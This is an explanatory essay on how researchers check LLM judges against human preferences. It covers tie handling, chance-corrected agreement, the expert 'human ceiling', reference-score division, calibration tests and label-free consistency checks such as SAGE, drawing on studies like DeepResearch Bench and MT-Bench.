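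A benchmark can also do without reference reports. In February 2026, Du and colleagues released DeepResearch Bench II, which checks reports against 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from articles by experts. LongCat scored highest of the four newer systems, with 51.35 out of 100. This score reflects how many criteria the reports meet, so it doesn't depend on what another system could write in April 2025, although the facts behind the criteria can still go out of date.

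## How judges are checked against human pairwise preferences

Researchers usually test a judge by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and measuring how often the judge makes the same choice. This pairwise agreement rate depends on the judge, how close the answers are in quality, and how researchers handle ties. In one 2023 study, the same judge agreed with people 54% or 85% of the time, depending only on whether ties counted.

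### Collecting human preferences

Zheng and colleagues collected preferences in two ways. For MT-Bench, they paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from two unnamed models on at least 20 questions each. The raters picked a winner or a tie, and were told to use ties sparingly. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors typed their own questions and learned the models' names only after voting. Arena covers a wider range of questions, but only MT-Bench has several people's votes on the same answers, which are needed to measure how often people agree.

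This kind of study takes much more work when the answers are long reports. To check DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. The experts spent an average of 1.5 hours on the four reports for each task, or about 22 minutes per report. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes, so hurried reading may explain some of the disagreement between experts.

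Agreement also depends on whether people see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people read a judge's scores and reasoning on 254 DeepResearch Bench criteria and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. This is a much easier test than matching a blind vote. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched only about 66% of raters' votes. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater its explanation, and raters called it reasonable 75% of the time. If raters had also accepted every verdict they agreed with, they would have called about 91.5% of all verdicts reasonable (66 + 0.75 × 34).

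### Turning scores into preferences

To compare pointwise scores with human preferences, researchers count the answer with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. Some also count small differences as ties, as Wu and colleagues did for differences of less than one point out of 100.

A judge whose scores have decimals rarely gives exact ties, so it misjudges most pairs that people called equal. Even with the one-point rule, Wu and colleagues' method identified none of the seven ties among 80 pairs of research reports. It matched 69 of the 80 human preferences, or 86.25%. Leaving out the seven ties would raise this to 69 of 73, or 94.5%.

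Giving ties more weight can change which method looks best. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the three possible outcomes (a win for either report or a tie), however rare each is. A rival method called OpenRS had the highest macro-F1, 0.614, compared with 0.602 for the method by Wu and colleagues, although OpenRS matched only 78.75% of the preferences.

Human scores may also need converting into preferences. Du and colleagues derived preferences from the average of three experts' scores for each report. Averaging can hide disagreement. If three experts give one report a 10, a 6 and a 6, and all give another a 7, the first wins by 7.33 to 7, although two of the three preferred the second.

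### Ties in the MT-Bench study

The MT-Bench study is now mainly history, but later papers still cite its agreement rates. Zheng and colleagues counted agreement in two ways. The first includes ties, and treats a pairwise verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. Random guessing would match a third of the votes. The second keeps only the cases where both sides picked a winner, so guessing would match half. The table shows agreement with a human rater on the first question of each conversation:

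| Compared with a human rater | Ties included | Ties dropped | Share of votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise comparison | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4, pointwise scoring | 60% | 85% | 58% |
| Claude-v1, pairwise comparison | 54% | 85% | 48% |
| Another human rater | 63% | 81% | 66% |

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This result comes from the figures that exclude ties.

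The three judging methods gave a usable verdict on different shares of the votes, but they look equally good when ties are dropped. In pairwise judging, GPT-4 picked the same winner as the human rater in about 54% of all cases (0.85 × 0.64), and Claude-v1 did so in only 41%. Claude-v1 had a strong position bias, and dropping its contradictory verdicts as ties removes many of its hardest cases.

The remaining pairs are also easier on average. With ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. A study can therefore get a high agreement rate by choosing pairs in which one answer is obviously better.

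Judge models also agree with each other more often when ties are excluded. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, found that three judges agreed in 66% to 76% of cases with ties included and 82% to 91% without them. It compares these rates with human agreement on MT-Bench, but people may agree more or less often about emotional support than about MT-Bench answers.

Dropping pairs without a preference can also leave very little of the data. In *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks for businesses, people compared reports by GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B. They judged most outputs "both bad". When they did express a preference, they preferred GPT-5 in 61.1% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure whether either model's reports were good enough to use.

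### Correcting for chance

Two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a judge and a person would agree if each kept their overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose both prefer model A in 90% of pairs. They would agree by chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If each model won half of the pairs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives this as the reason kappa can be low when one model wins most comparisons, even though the judges agree on most of them.

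Different agreement rates can have the same kappa because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of conversations with people who have dementia, preferences derived from a judge's scores matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a judge checked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria and agreed with one of two human graders 87.0% of the time, also with a kappa of 0.64. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 48% in the first study and 64% in the second.

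*LLMAdBench* found that large differences in how often judges declare ties change both raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance. Whichever measure a study uses, readers need to know the number of ties and the share of pairs dropped.

### The DeepResearch Bench study

Du and colleagues tested their scoring method on the 50 Chinese tasks in DeepResearch Bench. Four systems wrote a report for each task, and three experts scored all four. Four reports make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs in total. The full method shows the judge a reference report and publishes the reference share. The table compares it with several variants, in percent:

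| Method | Pairwise agreement rate | Correlation of the systems' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.33 | 99.54 |
| Candidate and reference in reversed order | 69.56 | 97.20 |
| Same fixed criteria for every task | 68.33 | 98.73 |
| No reference | 66.56 | 97.46 |
| Plain prompt | 58.89 | 98.89 |
| Between experts | 68.44 | – |

The 300 pairs aren't independent, because each report appears in three pairs and all six pairs in a task share the same topic and experts. If they were independent, the standard error of the 71.33% would be √(0.7133 × 0.2867 / 300), or 2.6 percentage points. At the other extreme, if a judge got either all six pairs in a task right or all six wrong, there would be only 50 independent results and the standard error would be 6.4 points. The true standard error must lie between the two.

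The full method's lead of 12.4 points over the plain prompt is therefore probably real. Its leads over the reversed order (1.8 points) and the experts' agreement with each other (2.9 points) could easily be due to chance. The lead of 4.8 points over the version without a reference is harder to assess, because both versions judged the same pairs. If their verdicts differed on 20% of those pairs, the standard error of the difference would be at least 2.6 points, and the evidence for a real difference would be fairly weak.

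When Du and colleagues compared judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human preferences 71.33% of the time, o4-mini 70.89%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.78% and o3 68.11%. They chose Gemini partly on these results, but the study can't show that it agreed with people more often than o4-mini or Claude, which scored within 0.6 percentage points of it.

### What the component tests measured

The test without a reference seems to have changed three things at once. The paper's prompt for scoring a single report contains only that report, and the judge gives one score per criterion. If the test used this prompt, the judge didn't read a reference text, score two reports side by side, or produce a reference score to divide by. The 4.8-point difference can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

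Division is the least likely cause, because it can change which report wins only if the reference's score varies between calls. To separate the effects, one could rank the reports by their undivided totals from the full method and see whether the agreement rate changes. This requires no new calls to the judge.

The plain prompt also differs from the others in more than one way. It asks for a single overall score without detailed criteria, and it puts the score before the justification, while the others put an analysis before each score. A single number also produces more ties than a weighted average of many scores. Agreement was 7.7 points higher with the version that has criteria but no reference than with the plain prompt, a larger gain than the reference and division together added. Removing all the weights lowered agreement by only 0.2 points.

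More recent results suggest that an elaborate scoring method isn't always better than a simple prompt. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the full reports with a direct prompt, and it matched 83.75% of the human preferences on 80 pairs (95% confidence interval 76% to 91%). The scoring methods of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks matched 63.75% (53% to 74%). This isn't a direct test of the reference share, because only 12 of the pairs came from DeepResearch Bench and the benchmarks' methods didn't all use the same judge.

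### Correlation across four systems

For the last column of the table above, Du and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the 50 tasks, did the same with the experts' scores, and correlated the two sets of averages. These correlations are much higher than the agreement rates. Averaging removes most of a judge's errors on individual reports, so a poor judge of single reports can still have the right averages. Even the plain prompt reached 98.89, although it agreed with people on fewer than 60% of pairs.

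The correlations are also based on only four averages, one per system. With so few, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation above 0.9 one time in twenty. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.79 to 1.00 for the full method and 0.56 to 1.00 for the plain prompt, so the difference between their correlations could easily be due to chance.

The correlation can be high even if the judge makes only one crude distinction. In the original benchmark results, two of the four commercial research systems scored clearly above the other two. If a judge gave the top two the same high score and the bottom two the same low score, its scores would have a correlation of 0.96 with these results, even though they would not show which of the top two was better.

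Other studies have found weaker agreement between judges and people on how systems rank. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested six judges on a benchmark of scientific questions and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.40 and 0.73. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means the judge ordered 70% of the pairs of systems as people did.

Correlations within each task better measure how well a judge compares reports. Du and colleagues also computed these, and the full method reached 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the plain prompt. They left out 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores were too inconsistent, so these figures apply only to tasks on which the experts agreed reasonably well. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also calculates correlations within each task. On 72 reports from six systems, its final scoring method had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with experts' overall ratings,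 compared with 0.60 for a simpler way of adding up the same verdicts.

### The human ceiling

The full method's agreement rate of 71.33% is higher than the 68.44% between experts, and Du and colleagues present this as evidence of the method's quality. The higher rate doesn't mean that the judge is better than an expert, because agreement between two experts is affected by the errors of both.

Suppose one report in each pair really is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the better report with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

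agreement between experts = q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree 68.44% of the time, q is about 0.80, meaning that each expert is right about 80% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with a single expert in about 80% of cases. A judge can therefore agree with an expert more often than the experts agree with each other, although *BLUEX v2* describes agreement between experts as a practical ceiling.

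A judge can reach higher agreement with a majority vote than with individual people, because a majority makes fewer errors than one person. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people and with the majority.

With q at 0.80, a majority of three experts would be right 90% of the time. The next table shows what this means for the DeepResearch Bench result:

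| The judge is compared with | Agreement of one more expert | Agreement of a perfect judge | Accuracy implied by 71.33% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at a time | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| The majority of three experts | 74% | 90% | 77% |

The judge would be more accurate than an expert, whose accuracy is 80%, in the first case and less accurate in the second. The formula in the paper compares the judge with the experts' average scores, which is closer to the second case. But the published percentages don't fit that formula. Out of 300 pairs, 199 matches would give 66.33% and 200 would give 66.67%, so 66.56% isn't possible. It does equal 599 out of 900, which could mean that the researchers compared the judge with each expert separately or ran it three times. In either case, the sampling error is too large to show firmly whether the judge or a typical expert is more accurate.

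The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. At the other extreme, experts might always agree on 37% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree with each other 68.44% of the time, but even the best judge could expect to match a single expert only that often. Experts may also share a preference, such as for longer reports, and a judge with the same preference would agree with them more often without being more accurate.

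*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reports that combine text and images, makes a similar comparison. Its judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 73.5% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 69.8%. Under the same assumptions, a fourth expert would match the majority 76% of the time, so the judge matched it slightly less often than a typical expert would.

A judge can predict the majority's choice better than a typical person can. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, while the judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. The formula gives each person an accuracy of 67%, so one more person would match the majority less often than the judge did, even if the majority were always right.

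### Comparing the scores themselves

Like correlation, pairwise agreement can't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether judges gave the same scores as people. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a known correct answer, and 54 language models did the same.

A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 did. The researchers then calculated the judge's average kappa with the three people and compared it with the kappas between the people themselves, which averaged 0.801:

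z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if its z was between −1 and 1. Of the judges that had passed the correlation test, 23 were human-like, four had a z above 1, and nine, including GPT-4o, agreed with people too little to pass this second test. They illustrate the difference between the two tests with a judge that gives scores 0.3 points too low, which could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

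The limits for z are somewhat arbitrary, and the standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of people. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same kappa (0.728 and 0.730), but their z values were −1.55 and −2.73. Between 18 and 33 judges would have passed, depending on where the researchers set the limit.

Han and colleagues call the four judges with a z above 1 "super-consistent". They suggest that these judges may make fewer errors than individual people, or may follow the majority and miss subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. Both explanations are compatible with how the human ceiling is calculated. The differences are also small, since the highest kappa for a judge was 0.813, compared with 0.801 between people.

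Han and colleagues suggest deciding between the explanations with tests in which the correct score is certain. This is feasible for their task, where every question has a known answer, but much harder for essays and research reports, where human opinions are often the only standard available.

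## What agreement with human preferences leaves untested

A preference between two answers to the same question shows only which answer won. A judge can pick the same winners as people and still give scores far too high, or miss the same errors people miss. Preferences also can't show whether the judge's scores should be divided by a reference answer's score.

### Why preferences can't test the division

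Suppose a judge gives two answers to one question the scores a and b, and the reference answer has a fixed score r above zero. The reference ratios of the two answers then differ by:

a/r − b/r = (a − b) / r

Their reference shares differ by:

a/(a + r) − b/(b + r) = r × (a − b) / ((a + r) × (b + r))

If no score is negative, the answer with the higher score also has the higher ratio and the higher share, and tied answers stay tied. The pairwise agreement rate is therefore exactly the same whether a study uses scores, ratios or shares, so a high rate is no evidence that dividing the scores is better than using them directly.

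The proof assumes that only equal scores count as ties. Researchers who also treat small differences as ties would have to adjust their threshold for each question, because a one-point difference in scores becomes a difference of 0.125 in the ratio if the reference scored 8, and 0.25 if it scored 4.

The result no longer holds if the judge scores the reference again beside each candidate, as in DeepResearch Bench. If the reference gets the score s beside the first answer and t beside the second, the first answer has the higher ratio only if:

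a/b > s/t

If the judge scores the reference differently in different calls, dividing each answer's score by the reference's score can reverse the order of two answers. Human preferences can be used to test whether these reversals make the judge more accurate. Higher agreement after division would suggest that the two scores in a call share errors that division cancels, but it wouldn't show that an answer with a ratio of 0.9 is 90% as good as the reference.

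Division can also change which system wins a benchmark, even with fixed reference scores. Here two systems answer two questions:

| Question | Reference score | System A | System B | Ratio, A | Ratio, B | Share, A | Share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.125 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

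System A has the higher average score, but B has the higher average ratio and share. An extra point adds 0.125 to the ratio on the first question and 0.5 on the second, because the reference answer scored poorly on the second. If people prefer A's answer on the first question and B's on the second, all three measures agree perfectly with their preferences, even though they don't all rank the same system first.

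To test the division itself, experts would need to rate both the candidates and the references on the same scale. Suppose the experts give a reference an 8, while the judge gives the reference a 9 and the candidate a 7. Dividing gives a predicted expert rating of 8 × 7/9 ≈ 6.2 for the candidate, subtracting gives 8 − (9 − 7) = 6, and using the judge's own score gives 7. Over many answers, researchers could see which prediction comes closest to the experts' ratings.

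### The same order with different gaps

The proof extends beyond division. Any formula that always turns a higher score into a higher result leaves every preference unchanged, even if it squeezes all the scores into the top tenth of the scale. Two judges can therefore agree with people equally often and still disagree about how good the answers are:

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Ratio, judge 1 | Ratio, judge 2 |
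|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 8.4 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Fair | 6 | 8.7 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reference | 8 | 8.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both judges put the answers in the same order. But the weak answer is less than half as good as the reference by one judge's scores, and nearly as good by the other's. Either judge could be used to pick the best of several answers, but someone who sets a pass mark, or reports that a system reached 94% of the reference's score, needs to know which judge is better calibrated.

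If many people vote on the same pair of answers, the size of the majority gives some information about the gap in quality. An answer that wins 95% of the votes probably has a clearer advantage than one that wins 55%. However, people can also agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference, such as a single spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers.

Absolute ratings by people give more direct evidence, and even a fairly small number can help. For Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges, subtracting each judge's average difference from human grades on ten essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 167 points out of 1,000. Using 100 essays reduced it to 160, and also adjusting the spread of each judge's grades reduced it to 154. More essays helped little because these corrections don't remove a judge's errors on particular essays.

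With a pass mark of 600 and Nova Lite as the judge, about a quarter of all essays were still wrongly passed or failed after the correction. The correction lowered the share of essays that failed despite a passing human grade from 56% to 10%, but it raised the share that passed despite a failing human grade from 1% to 16%.

Judges may also weigh particular mistakes differently from people. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of the same errors. In the condition with both text and images, people's ratings of colour errors and age errors differed by about 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by about 2, which could easily be chance. Correcting for how harsh a model is overall wouldn't fix this mismatch.

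In another test, graded degradation, researchers make an answer or a system worse in known steps and check whether the judge's scores fall. *GAUGE* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a customer service agent in 12 configurations, which shared the same prompt and tools and differed only in settings such as the maximum output length and the number of permitted steps. An automatic check of whether the agent had completed its tasks gave the degraded configurations an average of 0.05 and the others 0.65, so a judge that doesn't rank the degraded configurations last has clearly failed.

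This form of the test checks only whether the judge ranks very different systems in the right order. A test of calibration would need smaller steps between versions and expert ratings of each one, to show whether the judge's scores fall by the right amount.

### Faults that judges and people share

Human preferences are themselves an imperfect standard. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to use surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting to predict which answer people had preferred. On MT-Bench, one such program matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

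Better answers may also be longer or better formatted, so people who chose answers with these features weren't necessarily voting for style. But a 70% agreement rate with these votes would be weak evidence that a judge had assessed the content.

Votes on public websites carry the same risk. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when their information is no better, and that some visitors may not read both answers carefully.

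Careful readers miss errors too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of similar long answers, with one to three wrong names, numbers or dates inserted into one answer of each pair. When the three annotators picked a winner, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average.

A judge that caught every planted error would therefore agree with these annotators only about 77% of the time, and a judge that shared an annotator's mistakes would agree with that annotator more often. On data like these, choosing the judge with the highest agreement could mean choosing a less accurate one.

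A preference study can still reveal faults that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language model judges differed most from people in how strongly they favoured long and vague answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, more often than two human readers did on the same 30 pairs. GPT-4o chose formatted answers about as often as the readers did, so its preference may reflect a real advantage of the formatting.

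Faults that models share with people are harder to find. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tested reward models and found that their preference for answers that agreed with the user was about as strong as people's. Comparing the models' choices with human ones would not expose this preference as a problem.

Questions with objectively correct answers can separate judges that agree with human preferences about equally often. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1% of MT-Bench pairs without ties, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8%. Those results alone give almost no reason to prefer Claude, but on JudgeBench, Claude chose the right answer 95.6% of the time and Llama 66.4%. JudgeBench questions are also harder, so using correctness instead of human preference as the label may not explain the whole difference.

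Essays and advice have no answer key, but planted errors can partly replace one. A researcher adds a mistake to a good answer, keeps the style the same, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. The test should also include harmless changes, because a judge that lowers its score after every edit would otherwise pass every time.

Chen and colleagues edited claims about research findings in two ways. Some edits made a claim go further than its evidence, for example by dropping a "may" or extending a result from one region to all regions. Others changed only the tone, word order or formatting. Three people read every edited pair, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect.

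Each of the seven judges had a threshold set so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. They changed it after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a word such as "some" or "most", but after only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best but still missed more than two in five of the edits that should have mattered. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

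*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests judges only on whether claims overstate their evidence, so testing other criteria requires different edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automatically generates edits from a user's own data, both those that should reverse a verdict and those that change wording, format or length and should leave it the same.

### Agreement on older systems

Researchers usually check a judge once and then use it on systems that didn't exist at the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows what can go wrong. It used 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, a model trained to reason at length and an older or related model without that training wrote to the same premise. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

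Seven students of English and psychology picked the better story in each pair. The judge, a combination of several Llama and Qwen configurations, rated each story separately for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The researchers had tuned it on 97 older stories, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.644 with the average human rating. This figure is probably too high, because they used the same stories to choose the best configuration for each quality.

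| Comparison | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning length, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns count different things, which exaggerates the contrast. If four of seven readers had preferred the reasoning model in every pair, it would have received 57% of the votes but won 100% of the pairs by majority. The DeepSeek result doesn't depend on this difference in counting, because readers leaned towards DeepSeek-V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge and the readers agreed on overall preference in those pairs only 30% of the time.

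The readers hardly agreed with each other either. Two readers preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Under the simple model of independent errors from the previous section, even a perfect judge would match one reader only about 60% of the time. So the study shows that the judge had a nearly uniform preference where readers were divided, but not that it usually picked the worse story.

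Sentence length explains part of that preference. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, especially for engagement, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, so the judge must have preferred R1 for some other reason.

The older stories were written by people and by models from around 2023, and they varied more in quality. A judge can correlate well with human judgments on such a set by separating competent stories from poor ones, but that ability helps little when every story is competent. The study used only 20 premises and one type of judge, so it can't show how common the problem is.

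A fresh human check on the new systems can detect it, if the sample includes enough bad answers. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) rechecked a judge on 105 responses from five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. One question was whether each response gave a faithful description. The judge called all 105 faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 and missed the three they had found inaccurate.

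These figures give an agreement rate of 97% but a Cohen's kappa of zero, because a judge that always answers "faithful" would agree just as often without reading anything. A random sample from good systems will often contain very few failures. The researchers also checked a separate set of challenge cases, and planting errors could supply more failures.

A fixed test set can detect only changes in the judge itself, but it can be small. Sunkavalli calculated that regrading the same 20 essays would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four out of five changes in judge version. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, would have required about 100 essays.

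### Steady judges that disagree with people

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes the extreme case, a judge that marks every response as compliant with the rules.

Real judges can come surprisingly close to this. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100, and compared the averages with ratings from nine people:

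| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

Llama was the steadier but less accurate judge. The difference in correlation could be due to chance, but the difference in average distance is too large for that. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the judges' errors, because the average correlation between any two raters' scores was 0.967.

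The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human scores. A user who treated agreement between the models as a check on their accuracy would have been too confident in both.

The results also depended on the type of question. The correlations with human judgments were 0.592 for Llama and 0.678 for Qwen on factual questions, but 0.156 and 0.132 on writing tasks, although each category contained only 60 answers.

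The experiment is an extreme case because all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and both judges are old and small. Tiwari doesn't give the judges' temperature, and a low setting would make identical scores more likely. Still, the judges' average scores were so far from the human ones that repeating the calls could not have corrected them.

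### Testing judges without human labels

If human preferences are unreliable, researchers could instead test whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues for this approach and introduces SAGE, a test that needs no human labels.

SAGE uses 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers to the same question in both orders, which takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. SAGE then measures the share of pairs that get contradictory verdicts when the answers swap places, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

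If the answers have a correct ranking, the second measure sets a lower limit on the judge's errors. Correcting every wrong verdict would make the verdicts consistent, so the judge must have made at least as many errors as the smallest number of changes needed for consistency. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of these verdicts is wrong.

The number of contradictions sets no upper limit on a judge's errors. If the correct order is A, B, C and the judge consistently ranks the answers C, B, A, it never contradicts itself but gets all three pairs wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would also pass both of SAGE's tests perfectly, provided no two answers had the same length.

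Consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across 13 models, SAGE's two measures of inconsistency had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately deceptive answers, and 0.88 and 0.89 with error rates on 599 questions from RewardBench 2. More capable models probably do better on both counts, so SAGE is useful for narrowing down a list of judges. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular judge's consistent verdicts are right, and measuring it required labelled answers.

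SAGE also has a harder version in which one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, contradicted itself on 7.2% of pairs in the easy version and 25.0% in the hard one. This matters to anyone who uses a judge to choose among similar answers. The researchers estimate that human annotators would need 100 days and about $82,000 to make the same number of comparisons.

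They also tried the test on 20 graduate students, who gave contradictory verdicts on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. The researchers conclude that human annotation is not a reliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people, while each model's figure reflects only its own inconsistency. The human results are good evidence that one person's vote is a noisy label, but they don't show that the students were less consistent than the best models.

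Validating a judge's pairwise verdicts against human preferences doesn't establish that its pointwise scores are reliable. SAGE had each judge score answers separately, then checked whether the higher-scored answer also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the two formats matched on 77.7% of the easy pairs but only 41.5% of the hard ones, though tied scores may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, someone who plans to use pointwise scores should compare them with human judgments directly instead of relying on a study of pairwise verdicts.

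*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the two approaches in sequence. It first tests whether a judge stays consistent when the prompt is reworded, which needs no human labels, and compares the judge with people only if it passes. This way, experts don't spend time on judges that are plainly unstable.

A judge's uncertainty can also show where human checks would be most useful. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) calculated a range of plausible ratings for each judgment instead of a single number. Judgments with wider ranges tended to have larger errors (rank correlation 0.576 over 1,918 judgments). An expert could therefore start with the answers that have the widest ranges, but should also read some with narrow ranges, because those ratings can be wrong too.
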